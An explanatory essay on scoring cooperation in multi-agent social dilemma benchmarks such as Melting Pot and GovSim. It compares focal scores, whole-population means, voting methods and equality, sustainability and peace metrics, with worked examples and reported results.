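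Some of these placements are debatable. The Clean Up bots with a timetable alternate between 200 steps of cleaning and 200 of eating, regardless of what the visitors do, so one could move them to the top row. The suspicious bots in Clean Up 7 are in the top row because visitors can free-ride once the cleaning has started. Not everything in that row is harmful, since the altruists in Clean Up 0 hardly eat.

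Even so, the numbers are close enough for the averaging method to matter. Seven scenarios have bots that respond and six have bots that don't. If every game counts equally, the six slightly outweigh the seven, because two of them are in Territory, which has only four scenarios. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, three scenarios have retaliating bots and two have unconditional cooperators. The retaliating share is therefore 60%, again only just above 5/9, and replacing one of the three would lower it to 40%. The comparison is loose, because the contest's version has eight players and one of the two scenarios with unconditional cooperators has seven focal players, who mostly meet each other.

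In *Cooperative AI Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, one of the organisers claimed that agents would have to cooperate to attain a high return in these settings. That holds for many of the scenarios, but not for a lone visitor among unconditional cooperators or among idle bots in Territory. The contest report defines cooperative intelligence as the average focal score over a chosen distribution of scenarios. It makes a weaker claim about those scenarios, that the organisers restricted themselves to ones in which an agent *can* achieve its goals while promoting the total welfare of all players. A visitor among unconditional cooperators can do so, but it earns more by defecting. The organisers therefore considered welfare when choosing scenarios but did not include it in the score.

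The final 51 scenarios came from the same distribution, with changes to the number of focal players and the types of bots, so the development list is a reasonable guide to them, but not to their exact balance.

### Other ways of combining scenarios

The plain mean lets one very good result make up for several poor ones. Rescaled contest scores had no upper limit, and a team that beat the best baseline got more than 1. Suppose one team scores 2.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 in the four games, and another scores 1.0 in each. The first team has the higher mean, 1.05 to 1.00, despite scoring lower in three of the four games.

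*Melting Pot Contest* concludes that ranking teams within each game would have stopped them from winning overall by excelling in only a few games. In the example, the second team would come first in three games. However, ranks ignore the size of a lead, so a team gains as much by winning a game by 0.01 as by 2.

An interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest, which reduces the influence of extreme results. In the contest appendix, applying it to episodes brought the teams' scores closer together but did not change their order. This is good evidence that a few outliers did not produce the ranking. But in a social dilemma, the rare bad episodes may be the ones that matter. If two episodes in ten of Territory end in a war that leaves everyone with no points and the other eight yield 100 points each, the mean is 80 and the interquartile mean is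 100.

Voting methods treat each scenario as a voter that ranks the agents. The Borda count gives an agent one point for every agent ranked below it and adds up the points over all scenarios. Elo ratings treat each scenario as a match between every pair of agents. An agent rated 400 points above another should win about ten of their matches for every one it loses. If every pair meets equally often and the ratings are fitted to all the results at once, Elo puts the agents in the same order as the Borda count, because both orders depend on the number of matches won.

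The ten-round game shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose there are ten scenarios, six with retaliating bots and four with unconditional cooperators.

| Method | Constant defector | Constant cooperator | Share of retaliating bots the cooperator needs to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 28.4 | 30 | 56% |
| Mean after rescaling (random floor, best possible ceiling) | 0.46 | 0.14 | 71% |
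| Interquartile mean over scenarios | 24.8 | 30 | 53% |
| Scenarios won, only these two entered | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Borda count or Elo order, random player also entered | 14 wins | 12 wins | 67% |
| Lowest return in any scenario | 14 | 30 | 0% |

The cooperator beats the defector in six of the ten scenarios, but adding a random player puts the defector ahead under the Borda count. Against unconditional cooperators, the random player finishes between the two, so only the defector gains a win. Against retaliating bots, the random player finishes last, so both gain one. A tester can avoid this by comparing agents two at a time and asking which does better in most scenarios, but the results can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

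Taking the lowest return favours the cooperator most strongly, because even one retaliating bot can give the defector a very low score. In the four scenarios with unconditional cooperators, the bot gets 0 points from ten rounds with the defector and 30 from ten rounds with the cooperator, but none of the six rows would change if those bots had lost nothing.

In the public-good game with two focal players and six bots that always contribute, suppose each contribution gives every player 4 points instead of 3. If the focal players contribute, every player ends with 8 × 4 = 32 points. If the focal players each keep their 8 points, they end with 6 × 4 + 8 = 32 each, and the bots end with 24 each. The focal scores are identical, so no method that starts from a table of focal scores, whether it averages, ranks or votes, can separate the two choices unless the tester also gives it the bots' returns.

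## Adding up everyone's returns

Averaging over all eight players gives the two choices in the last example different scores. The mean return is 32 when the focal players contribute and (2 × 32 + 6 × 24) / 8 = 26 when they keep their points.

### The formula

The whole-population sum adds the returns of all N players, and the whole-population mean W divides that sum by N:

$$W = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

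Leibo and colleagues start from this mean, which they call per-capita return, and then exclude the bots to get the focal score. Write F for the focal score and B for the background return. The m focal players collect mF points between them, and the N − m bots collect (N − m)B. Adding these and dividing by N gives

$$W = \frac{m}{N} F + \frac{N-m}{N} B.$$

The weights depend only on how many players of each kind there are. In a game of eight, the focal score gets 75% of the weight when six players are focal, and 12.5% when the only focal player is a visitor.

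Any two of the three numbers determine the third. If W is 20 and the two focal players average 26, the six bots must average (8 × 20 − 2 × 26) / 6 = 18. But we can infer little from W alone about who earned what. W would also be 20 if the focal players averaged 5 and the bots averaged 25.

When the focal players change their behaviour and either they or the bots gain while the other group loses, W rises only if the combined gain is larger than the combined loss. In the original public-good example, the two focal players gain 4 points in total by holding back and the six bots lose 36, so the mean over all eight players falls by 4.

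### Studies without bots

Without bots, every player is a tested agent, so W equals F. In much of the research on social dilemmas, agents are trained and tested without bots, so researchers can report collective return without deciding whose returns to count.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) compared groups of five learning agents by collective return in Clean Up and in Harvest, an early version of Commons Harvest. Some agents lost reward whenever they were ahead of the others, and some whenever they were behind. Aversion to being ahead helped most in Clean Up, while aversion to being behind helped most in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent fined players who overharvested. Collective return measures how much this punishment benefits the group, but not whether the punishing agent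 gains or loses by it.

Recent work mostly follows the same practice. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds nine environments, most of them from Melting Pot, so that training runs at least 50 times faster. It reports the returns of groups that trained together, without Melting Pot's bots. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also uses collective return to choose which version of each learner to present.

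A high collective return from such a group doesn't show that its members would resist a selfish newcomer. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) states this limit for experiments in which every player runs the same program. The players there cooperate because they are optimised jointly, which the paper distinguishes from an equilibrium, where no individual could gain by behaving differently.

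When the players differ, it matters again whose returns are counted. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested large language models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. In their main test, five copies of one model play together, and the score is their mean return. They also ran an "arena" with five different models. In the Clean Up arena, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the other models almost stopped. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except the team of five Claudes. But Claude's own return fell far below what it had earned in that team, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

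This would look like a failure if Claude were the only focal player, but a success if one of the free riders were. The whole-population score would also be high. The arena used only three sampled versions of the game, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. In the harvesting game, Claude stopped holding back once it saw the others strip the trees, and the apples ran out about as early as in the weaker models' own teams.

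### The earlier games rescored

The table adds the whole-population mean to the examples from the discussion of the focal score.

| Game and bots | Focal players' behaviour | Focal score | Background return | Whole-population mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good, 2 focal players and 6 bots that contribute | Contribute | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| | Keep their points | 26 | 18 | 20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 focal players and 5 bots that cooperate | Cooperate with everyone | 21 | 21 | 21 |
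| | Cooperate only with own kind | 31 | 12 | 19.1 |
| | Defect on everyone | 27 | 12 | 17.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 3 focal players and 5 bots that defect | Cooperate with everyone | 6 | 19 | 14.1 |
| | Cooperate only with own kind | 11 | 7 | 8.5 |
| | Defect on everyone | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the bots contribute or cooperate, helpful behaviour scores highest on the whole-population mean. Focal players no longer gain by recognising their own kind and defecting on the bots, because each defection on a cooperating bot gives the focal player 2 points and takes 3 from the bot. Taking the partner's coins in Coins also lowers the total.

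The whole-population mean doesn't penalise every kind of free riding, and often it shouldn't. In the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three players clean. If enough players are already cleaning, one more may add less to the total by joining them than by eating apples that would otherwise go uneaten. The focal score rises whether a focal player eats spare apples or takes someone else's, but the mean rises only if that player gains more than the others lose.

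### Feeding players who give nothing back

The bottom three rows of the table are harder to defend. When the bots always defect, the mean is highest when the focal players cooperate anyway and let the bots exploit them. Each time a focal player does this, it gives up 1 point and the bot gains 4.

In *Role Play* (2024), an agent that had to adapt to different partners in two-player Clean Up learnt to clean all the time when its partner was selfish. A player who only cleans collects no apples, so its focal score would be zero, while the collective return would include the apples its partner ate.

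Whether this is a fault depends partly on whom the bots represent. If they represent people who can't or won't help but whose welfare still matters, it may be right to give up 1 point so that they get 4. But if they represent rival systems that take whatever they can, a developer is unlikely to want an agent that supports them indefinitely.

Bots that respond to their partners can also change the result. Suppose a bot defects until its partner has defected once, then cooperates from then on. Over ten rounds, a partner who always cooperates earns the pair a total of 10 × 5 = 50 points. A partner who defects in the first round and cooperates afterwards earns them 2 + 9 × 6 = 56. Defecting once raises the total here because it changes the bot's behaviour, whereas defecting against a bot that never changes can only lower the total.

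Resisting aggression also raises the total return when the aggression is destructive. The aggressive bots in Territory: Rooms permanently destroy walls as they invade, so a focal population that keeps them out may save more reward than the invaders would have gained.

### Harm that raises the total

The whole-population mean rises whenever harm to one agent brings another a larger gain. In a two-player social dilemma as defined at the start, exploiting a cooperator always lowers the mean compared with mutual cooperation. The definition requires 2R > T + S, or equivalently R − S > T − R, so the victim loses more than the exploiter gains.

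Later definitions for larger groups leave this condition out. The one Hughes and colleagues use, which *SocialJax* adopts, requires that players do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects or when they are exploited, and that they have a reason to defect. Chicken qualifies. In Melting Pot's version, two doves get 6 points together, while a hawk and a dove get 7.

In the earlier example with five focal players and three dove bots, everyone earns 21 if the focal players always play dove. If the focal players play hawk against the bots and dove with each other, they earn 27 each and the bots earn 16 each. The whole-population mean rises from 21 to (5 × 27 + 3 × 16) / 8 = 22.9, so both scores increase when the focal players favour their own kind at the bots' expense.

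A starker case is a scenario in Territory: Open where eight focal players share the map with a bot that claims as much as it can but rarely fires. Leibo and colleagues write that the right response is often to shoot it early, so that the others can divide the map in peace. Suppose the map yields 900 points. Nine players sharing it equally get 100 each. If eight remove the ninth and take over its share, they get 112.5 each and the ninth gets nothing, but the mean over all nine is still 100. If removing the bot also ends disputes over walls, the mean goes up.

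When the total return rises, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. In Chicken, the focal players gain 30 points in all and the bots lose 15, so a transfer could leave everyone better off. But the games generally offer no way to make that transfer, and the score is the same whether or not anyone makes it.

### Visitors, zero-sum games and units

A lone visitor's own return makes up very little of the mean, so a low score may reflect bots that fight among themselves, whatever the visitor does. This matters less when every developer's agent meets the same bots, because differences in score still come from what the visitors did, including what they did to the bots.

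Those differences are harder to measure, though. If one visitor among eight players improves its own return by 8 points and the bots' returns stay the same, the mean rises by 1 point. If all eight returns vary independently and by the same amount from episode to episode, averaging them reduces the random variation by a factor of √8 but the visitor's improvement by a factor of 8. A tester then needs about eight times as many episodes to detect the improvement as when scoring the visitor alone. With m focal players out of N, the factor is N/m. This is only a rough guide because returns in a shared game aren't independent.

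The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit more carefully by averaging what a player adds to every possible group of the other players. Tešić and colleagues note that calculating it takes a lot of computation because there are so many groups.

In zero-sum games, the whole-population mean is always 0, so the identity becomes mF = −(N − m)B and the focal agents gain exactly what the bots lose. In one scenario of King of the Hill, a team paintball game, agents trained with V-MPO averaged 627.8 points in 2021 and agents trained with A3C averaged −895.0. The average over both teams is 0 in each case. Rescaling this average fails because the floor and the ceiling are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

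The total return in a zero-sum game is constant, so it can't be used to distinguish a skilled team from a poor one, which a benchmark for algorithms needs to do. A defender of the total can answer that a measure of the group's welfare should be constant here, because nothing the players do makes the group as a whole better or worse off.

Adding returns also assumes that a point is worth the same to every player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 3, so the total falls by 1. If the designer doubles all of the exploiter's rewards, the exploiter's preferences between outcomes stay the same, but its gain becomes 4 and the same behaviour now raises the total by 1, only because the units changed.

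Within a single game, the designer can make players' returns comparable by defining what the points mean. In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry gives a player 2 points if it is the player's favourite colour and 1 if it isn't, so the points express how strong the preference is. Adding returns is harder to justify when the players stand for different people or organisations, whose rewards have no common unit.

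*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* includes tests in which rewards differ between agents, and it selects its learners by Nash welfare as well as by collective return. Nash welfare multiplies the players' returns instead of adding them, so doubling one player's rewards doubles the result for every behaviour and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the product makes little sense when returns can be negative, as in Coins, and it can still favour players who cooperate with defectors. In the table's last example, the geometric mean, which ranks behaviours in the same order as the product, is 12.3 for focal players who cooperate with everyone and 8.3 for those who cooperate only with their own kind.

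### Training on everyone's return, testing on the focal score

Developers can also train agents to maximize everyone's return, as Leibo and colleagues did in 2021 with prosocial versions of A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. The prosocial agents had lower focal scores overall than agents trained on their own rewards, although bots generally received higher returns when playing with the prosocial agents.

One reason, already seen in the Stag Hunt, is that they have only learnt to cooperate with other cooperators, so defectors can exploit them. Leibo and colleagues' results for Commons Harvest: Open show this. The table gives the focal players' mean return in self-play and alongside two or six bots that overharvest and fire at other players.

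| Algorithm | Rewards in training | Self-play | With two bots | With six bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | Own | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| A3C | Shared | 51.2 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| OPRE | Own | 16.2 | 16.1 | 16.7 |
| OPRE | Shared | 64.0 | 23.7 | 10.4 |
| V-MPO | Own | 16.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 |
| V-MPO | Shared | 65.7 | 24.5 | 13.4 |

The selfish agents strip the trees whoever they play with, and earn about 16. An agent acting at random earns 30 in self-play because it leaves more apples to regrow. Among themselves, the prosocial agents earn three or four times as much as the selfish agents, but they lose most of that advantage when two bots join and earn less than the selfish agents when there are six. Each row comes from a single training run, but all three algorithms show the same pattern.

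Exploitation can't explain every low score. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosocial A3C agent scored only 5.7 when placed with seven bots that nearly always cooperate, compared with 20.0 among other prosocial agents. An ordinary A3C agent scored 30.9 with the same bots, presumably by defecting on them, but that doesn't explain why the prosocial agent did so much worse with cooperative strangers than with cooperative teammates. The prosocial agent may have interacted with the bots less often. With six focal players and two such bots, the prosocial agents scored higher, 13.7 to 10.7.

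Shared rewards also make learning harder, which can produce the lazy agents mentioned earlier. Suppose seven players in Clean Up each receive the average of all their rewards. An apple then adds only 1/7 of a point to the reward of the player who picks it, and that small change is mixed in with the effects of the other six players' actions. Working out which action caused which reward is called the credit assignment problem.

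Results from the substrate with two chemical cycles distinguish this explanation from exploitability. In self-play, OPRE agents trained on their own rewards averaged 237.9, while those trained on shared rewards averaged 5.1. No strangers were present to exploit them, so the difference must come from what they had learnt. Leibo and colleagues suspect that training on shared rewards produced lazy agents.

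In Clean Up, sharing rewards helped. Under all three algorithms, the agents trained on their own rewards earned nothing in self-play, while the prosocial agents averaged 36.9, 72.8 and 188.6. With unfamiliar bots, prosocial A3C and V-MPO agents scored higher than the ordinary ones in all six scenarios. With OPRE, each kind of agent scored higher in three scenarios.

When Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022, the overall results were similar, but prosocial agents did best in the Stag Hunt, where they had scored lower in every scenario with bots in 2021. The 2022 experiments used modified agents, new scenarios and three training runs instead of one, so it's hard to say what reversed the result. Agapiou and colleagues describe their figures as a rough indication of what standard methods achieve.

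Newer experiments suggest that partial sharing is often enough. In *SocialJax*, Guo and colleagues varied how much another player's reward counts relative to an agent's own, from 0 (own rewards only) to 1 (fully shared). The agents trained and played together, and the table shows their mean returns.

| Environment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
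| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinements | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Clean Up, agents that gave the others' rewards half weight achieved almost twice the group return of agents that gave them full weight, even though the full-weight agents were training directly for that return. This fits the credit assignment explanation well. The half-weight result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 340, but the gap is more than twice that. In the other two games, full weight worked best.

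However, partial reward sharing doesn't protect cooperators from strangers. When Guo and colleagues mixed agents trained on shared rewards with agents trained on their own rewards, a single selfish agent in Commons Harvest: Open severely reduced everyone else's return. It took the last apple in each patch, while the cooperators tended to hold back even more.

Agents can respond to this by making their generosity conditional. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) built agents that give part of their reward to others. Each agent estimates how friendly another player is by comparing the value of that player's action with the average value of the actions it might have taken instead. It then gives more to friendlier players, so a player who takes without helping should soon receive less.

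Another approach is to train agents against a variety of co-players. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents learnt to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they trained against a mixed pool of learning agents and simple preset policies. Agents that trained only against one other learner ended in mutual defection. Agents that learn to adapt to a partner can still be exploited. In the same experiments, a new agent learnt to extort an adaptive one and take the larger share of the reward. But when two agents trained to extort played each other and continued learning, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

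## Describing the group by efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

A total or a mean shows how much the players collected, but not how they divided it, when they collected it or whether they fought over it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed describing a group with four numbers, called social outcome metrics. Later studies of social dilemmas have usually kept some of the four and replaced others to suit the game.

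### The four formulas

Suppose N players take part in an episode of T steps. Write $r_{i,t}$ for the reward player $i$ receives at step $t$ and $R_i$ for its return. The metrics are

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}\right], \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i},$$

$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i\right], \qquad P = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i \sum_t I(o_{i,t})\right]}{T},$$

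where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over episodes.

Efficiency (U, for "utilitarian") is the whole group's reward per step. The paper's text describes it as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps, T. Multiplying U by T/N, where N is the number of players, gives the whole-population mean, so behaviours rank in the same order under both measures when T and N are fixed.

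Equality (E) is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. The double sum adds up the differences between players' returns, counting each pair twice, and the denominator scales the result by the group's total return. If two players have returns of 30 and 10, the double sum is 20 + 20 = 40 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 40 = 160, so E is 0.75. If everyone has the same return, E is 1.

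Sustainability (S) is the mean of $t_i$ over the players, where $t_i$ is the average step at which player $i$ receives a positive reward. For example, a player who eats apples at steps 100, 200 and 600 has a $t_i$ of 300. A low S usually means that the players ate nearly everything early.

Peace (P) is the average number of players in the game per step. In the game the paper studies, a player hit by a beam sits out for 25 steps. $I(o_{i,t})$ is 1 if player $i$'s observation at step $t$ shows that it is sitting out, and 0 otherwise. If 12 players play for 1,000 steps and there are 40 hits, the players miss 40 × 25 = 1,000 of their 12,000 turns, so P is 11,000 / 1,000 = 11.

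When only one agent is learning, researchers can track its progress by its expected return. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track progress in games with mixed incentives, because every player may get better at collecting rewards while the group as a whole collects less. This is convincing as a point about description, but even with the four metrics, anyone choosing between two agents must still decide how much efficiency to give up for more equality.

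### How the metrics moved in the 2017 experiments

Perolat and colleagues tried the metrics in the commons game, the predecessor of Harvest. As in Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby. Each player learnt independently from its own rewards. Hitting another player earned no reward and only kept that competitor away for 25 steps.

A player who learnt alone on a small map came close to the best possible policy, which leaves enough apples to regrow. Groups went through three phases. The first, which the paper calls naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. The players moved more or less at random, and apples stayed plentiful. Efficiency was near the highest level it reached. Peace rose because firing brought the players no benefit and they soon stopped.

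The players then became so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. Sustainability dropped sharply, and at the low point the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when acting at random.

From about episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity, the players learnt to fire at one another, first when apples were scarce and later also when they were plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability climbed back to slightly above their original levels. Players who are sitting out can't eat, so fewer players were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. In a version without the beam, where peace is at its maximum by definition, the players often used up the apples before the episode ended.

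More fighting doesn't always raise the total, though. Perolat and colleagues also mixed policies that fire with policies that don't, both from late in training. A player earned more with a firing policy whatever the others used, so self-interested players would all fire. But the average return was highest when seven of the players didn't fire.

Two further experiments let players keep others away from the apples. In the first, only one of the twelve players had a beam. It learnt to guard a small territory and harvest it sustainably, and it earned more than the other eleven, who mostly exhausted the rest of the map. In the second, all players had beams, and the researchers compared four maps with different walls and apple locations. Equality was lower on maps with single-entrance rooms, which are easy to defend. The first player to learn how to hold a room could take most of the rewards for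 a long time. On the basic single-entrance map, that player's lead eventually faded, but when one room had faster-growing apples, the others never caught up.

The equality metric doesn't capture this last difference. If one player takes most of the apples in each episode, E is equally low whether that player is always the same or changes between episodes, although in the second case the players end up with similar totals over many episodes. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked the early leader's rewards separately.

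### Variants for other games

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues kept three of the metrics but dropped peace. In their versions of Clean Up and Harvest, a player who is hit loses 50 points instead of 25 steps of play, and the player who fires loses 1 point. For Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues also measured contribution to the public good as the number of waste cells the players clean. Because this is a total, it doesn't show which players did the cleaning. In their successful groups of five, two players regularly cleaned large amounts of waste.

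Each fine removes 51 points from the group's total, so the group's return also differs from the number of apples it eats. In Harvest, the groups with a player who punished overharvesting ate many more apples but lost a large part of the gain to fines. The researchers reported apple consumption next to collective return, which made this loss visible.

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that match how helpful or harmful another player has been. It defined sustainability as the average share of the episode that had passed when each apple was collected. Perfectly even harvesting gives 0.5, and the selfish agents in Harvest got 0.1. This version makes it easier to compare games of different lengths, but it appears to give equal weight to every apple rather than every player. Suppose one player guards a territory and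 collects 100 apples evenly over 1,000 steps, while eleven others collect 10 apples each around step 100. Averaging over players gives (500 + 11 × 100) / 12 ≈ 133, or 0.13 of the episode. Averaging over apples gives 0.29, because nearly half of the apples went to the player with the territory.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, measured work as well as reward. Their contribution metric is the average number of players cleaning at each step, so it counts effort even if it is badly timed or badly aimed. Their "mutual" metric applies the equality formula to the time each player spends cleaning. In two-player Clean Up, agents trained on the mean of both players' rewards had a contribution of 0.28 and a mutual score of 0, since one player did all the cleaning. Agents trained to value equal rewards as well as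 others' rewards had a contribution of 0.30 and a mutual score of 0.74. The two pairs did almost the same amount of work, but the second pair's efficiency was 0.31, compared with 0.18 for the first.

### Language models sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapted the metrics to agents built on large language models. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. From a full lake, the group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent.

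Survival time is the number of months before collapse, up to 12, and survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. Efficiency is the total catch divided by the 600 tons that a group could take sustainably in a year, with a maximum of 1. Equality uses the 2017 formula. Over-use is the share of individual catches that exceed a sustainable limit.

The table shows six of the models Piatti and colleagues tested, with 15 runs each over three versions of the game.

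| Model | Survival rate | Months survived | Efficiency | Equality | Over-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% | 10.8% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% | 91.4% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52.0% | 93.6% | 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 1.1 | 16.9% | 91.2% | 35.3% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 91.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 57.3% | 20.0% |

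Claude-3 Opus and Claude-3 Haiku had nearly the same equality, even though Haiku's groups emptied the lake in the first month. Over-use is also misleading for Llama-3-8B, which scored slightly lower on it than Opus. The metric counts how many catches were too large, not by how much, so a single agent that takes most of the fish adds only one to the count. The low equality of the Llama groups fits this explanation.

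The over-use formula is also flawed as printed, because it compares each agent's catch with the amount the whole group can sustainably take. Five agents could empty a full lake by catching 20 tons each, and none would exceed the limit of 50. But the published results can't come from applying this formula to actual catches. At most one agent can catch more than half of the lake, so over-use in the first month could not exceed 20%, while Haiku's figure is 35.7%. The software probably uses an equal share as the limit or counts the amounts agents asked for.

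Piatti and colleagues also tested what helps groups survive. Reminding each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount helped groups last four months longer on average and raised efficiency by 24 percentage points. Removing the discussions increased over-use by about 22%. The models they tested are now old, but researchers still use the simulation and its metrics, often selectively. *Theory of Scene* (2026) summarises a run by survival and total gain, which leaves out how the agents divided the catch. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports five of the original measures but also combines them into a single weighted score that emphasises survival and low over-use. This makes conditions easier to compare, but the weights determine how much inequality longer survival can offset.

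Two other successors raise the question of what a group could have achieved. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) multiplies what is left of the resource by a random factor between 1 and 3 each cycle. A catch of 40 from a stock of 100 is then sustainable if the factor is 2, but not if it is 1.5, so the stock can shrink through bad luck as well as greed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares the agents with a planner who controls everyone's use, to check whether the resource could still have been sustained. Without such a comparison, a low survival rate could mean either that the agents managed the resource badly or that it could not have been sustained at all.

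Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, deliberately made it impossible for the full group to survive. Five agents each need 7 units of fish per round, but the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28, enough for only four. The agents can propose and vote on laws written as short computer programs, including laws that exile a member. The main measure counts a run as successful if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if agents were exiled.

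In the basic version, 2.5% of runs succeeded. Turning on extended reasoning raised this to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and so did giving the community savings. But all 11 successes with extended reasoning involved removing members, while 10 of the 11 with savings kept all five agents. A group that stayed together can therefore get the same survival score as one that survived by expelling someone.

### Equality within and between groups

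When every player is under test, the formulas use everyone's returns. With a background population, researchers can calculate each metric for the focal players, the background bots or everyone. Efficiency is then the focal score, the background return or the whole-population mean, apart from scale. For the other metrics, the choice of group can hide what a tester wants to know.

In the public-good example, two focal players meet six bots that always contribute. The table gives the equality for both choices.

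| Choice of the focal pair | Among the focal pair | Among the bots | Over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute (24 points each, bots 24) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither contributes (26 points each, bots 18) | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |

If the focal players free-ride, there are 12 pairs of one focal player and one bot, and the returns in each pair differ by 8 points. Counting each pair twice gives 192. The total return is 160, so E = 1 − 192 / (2 × 8 × 160) = 0.925. If equality is calculated separately for the focal players and the bots, it is perfect whether or not the focal players free-ride, because neither calculation compares a focal player with a bot. Melting Pot's designers measured equality among the bots, which also leaves out this comparison.

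When returns are equal within each group, the formula reduces to a simple comparison:

$$E = 1 - |\text{focal share of the points} - \text{focal share of the places}|.$$

The two free riders hold 25% of the places and receive 52 of the 160 points, or 32.5%, a difference of 0.075. A lone visitor with the same advantage over the other players would affect the metric even less. If a lone visitor earns twice as much as each of seven bots, it gets 2/9 of the points with 1/8 of the places, and E is still 0.90, which looks close to perfect equality.

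Equality calculated over all players also doesn't show which group has higher returns. The next table uses the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with three focal players and five bots.

| Focal players' behaviour | Equality if the bots always cooperate | Equality if the bots always defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 1 | 0.78 |
| Cooperate only with own kind | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Defect on everyone | 0.80 | 1 |

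Equality is almost the same when focal players exploit cooperating bots (0.77) as when defecting bots exploit cooperating focal players (0.78), so a tester also needs each group's mean return to see who gained.

In a GovSim experiment, Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a way of sharing for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and equality fell from 94.4% to 71.7%. The newcomer made up 20% of the group, so if the original four caught equal amounts, it would have to catch about 48% of the fish to bring equality down to 71.7%. Unequal catches among the original four could also have lowered equality, and the published averages don't separate the two causes.

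In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) reports over-use separately by role, because a group figure doesn't show who is responsible. In his simulation, SovSim, three ordinary agents draw money from a shared pool, and a fourth, more powerful agent then chooses how much of the remainder to take. The amount left in the pool doubles each round, up to a limit. Borah measures over-use by comparing each withdrawal with an equal share of the sustainable amount. Over-use was 8.9% in groups without a powerful agent and reached 100% for some powerful agents.

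Peace also needs to be calculated over all players, not just the focal ones. Suppose three focal players keep each of five bots out of the game 40% of the time by shooting them, and nobody hits the focal players. Peace among the focal players is then 3 out of 3, a perfect result for the aggressors. Over everyone it is 3 + 5 × 0.6 = 6 out of 8. Even the figure for all players doesn't show who fired, so the tester also has to count the shots by group.

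### What a good value can hide

Equality can be high even when every player does badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table, equality is perfect when everyone defects and earns 7 points. In Wei and colleagues' experiments with two-player Harvest, selfish agents had the highest equality of all the methods, 0.99, but an efficiency of only 0.49. Agents trained to value others' rewards and equality had slightly lower equality, 0.96, and an efficiency of 0.72. Eccles and colleagues found that equality in Harvest stayed high throughout training. Players who strip the apples at about the same speed end up with about the same amount.

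*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) obtained equality with a learning algorithm that compares only outcomes in which every agent takes the same action and picks the best of these. Groups of up to 200 such agents sustained GovSim's fishery with equal catches. In a game that treats all players alike, identical actions give equal expected returns whether everyone conserves fish or everyone overfishes, so the fishery's survival is better evidence of cooperation here than the equal catches. Bharadwaj et al. acknowledge that these agents are vulnerable to defectors.

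In Rehm's scarce lake, higher equality accompanied worse survival. The Gini coefficient, for which lower values mean more equality, was 8.7% in the basic version, where almost every community failed, and 17.4% with extended reasoning, where more communities survived by exiling members.

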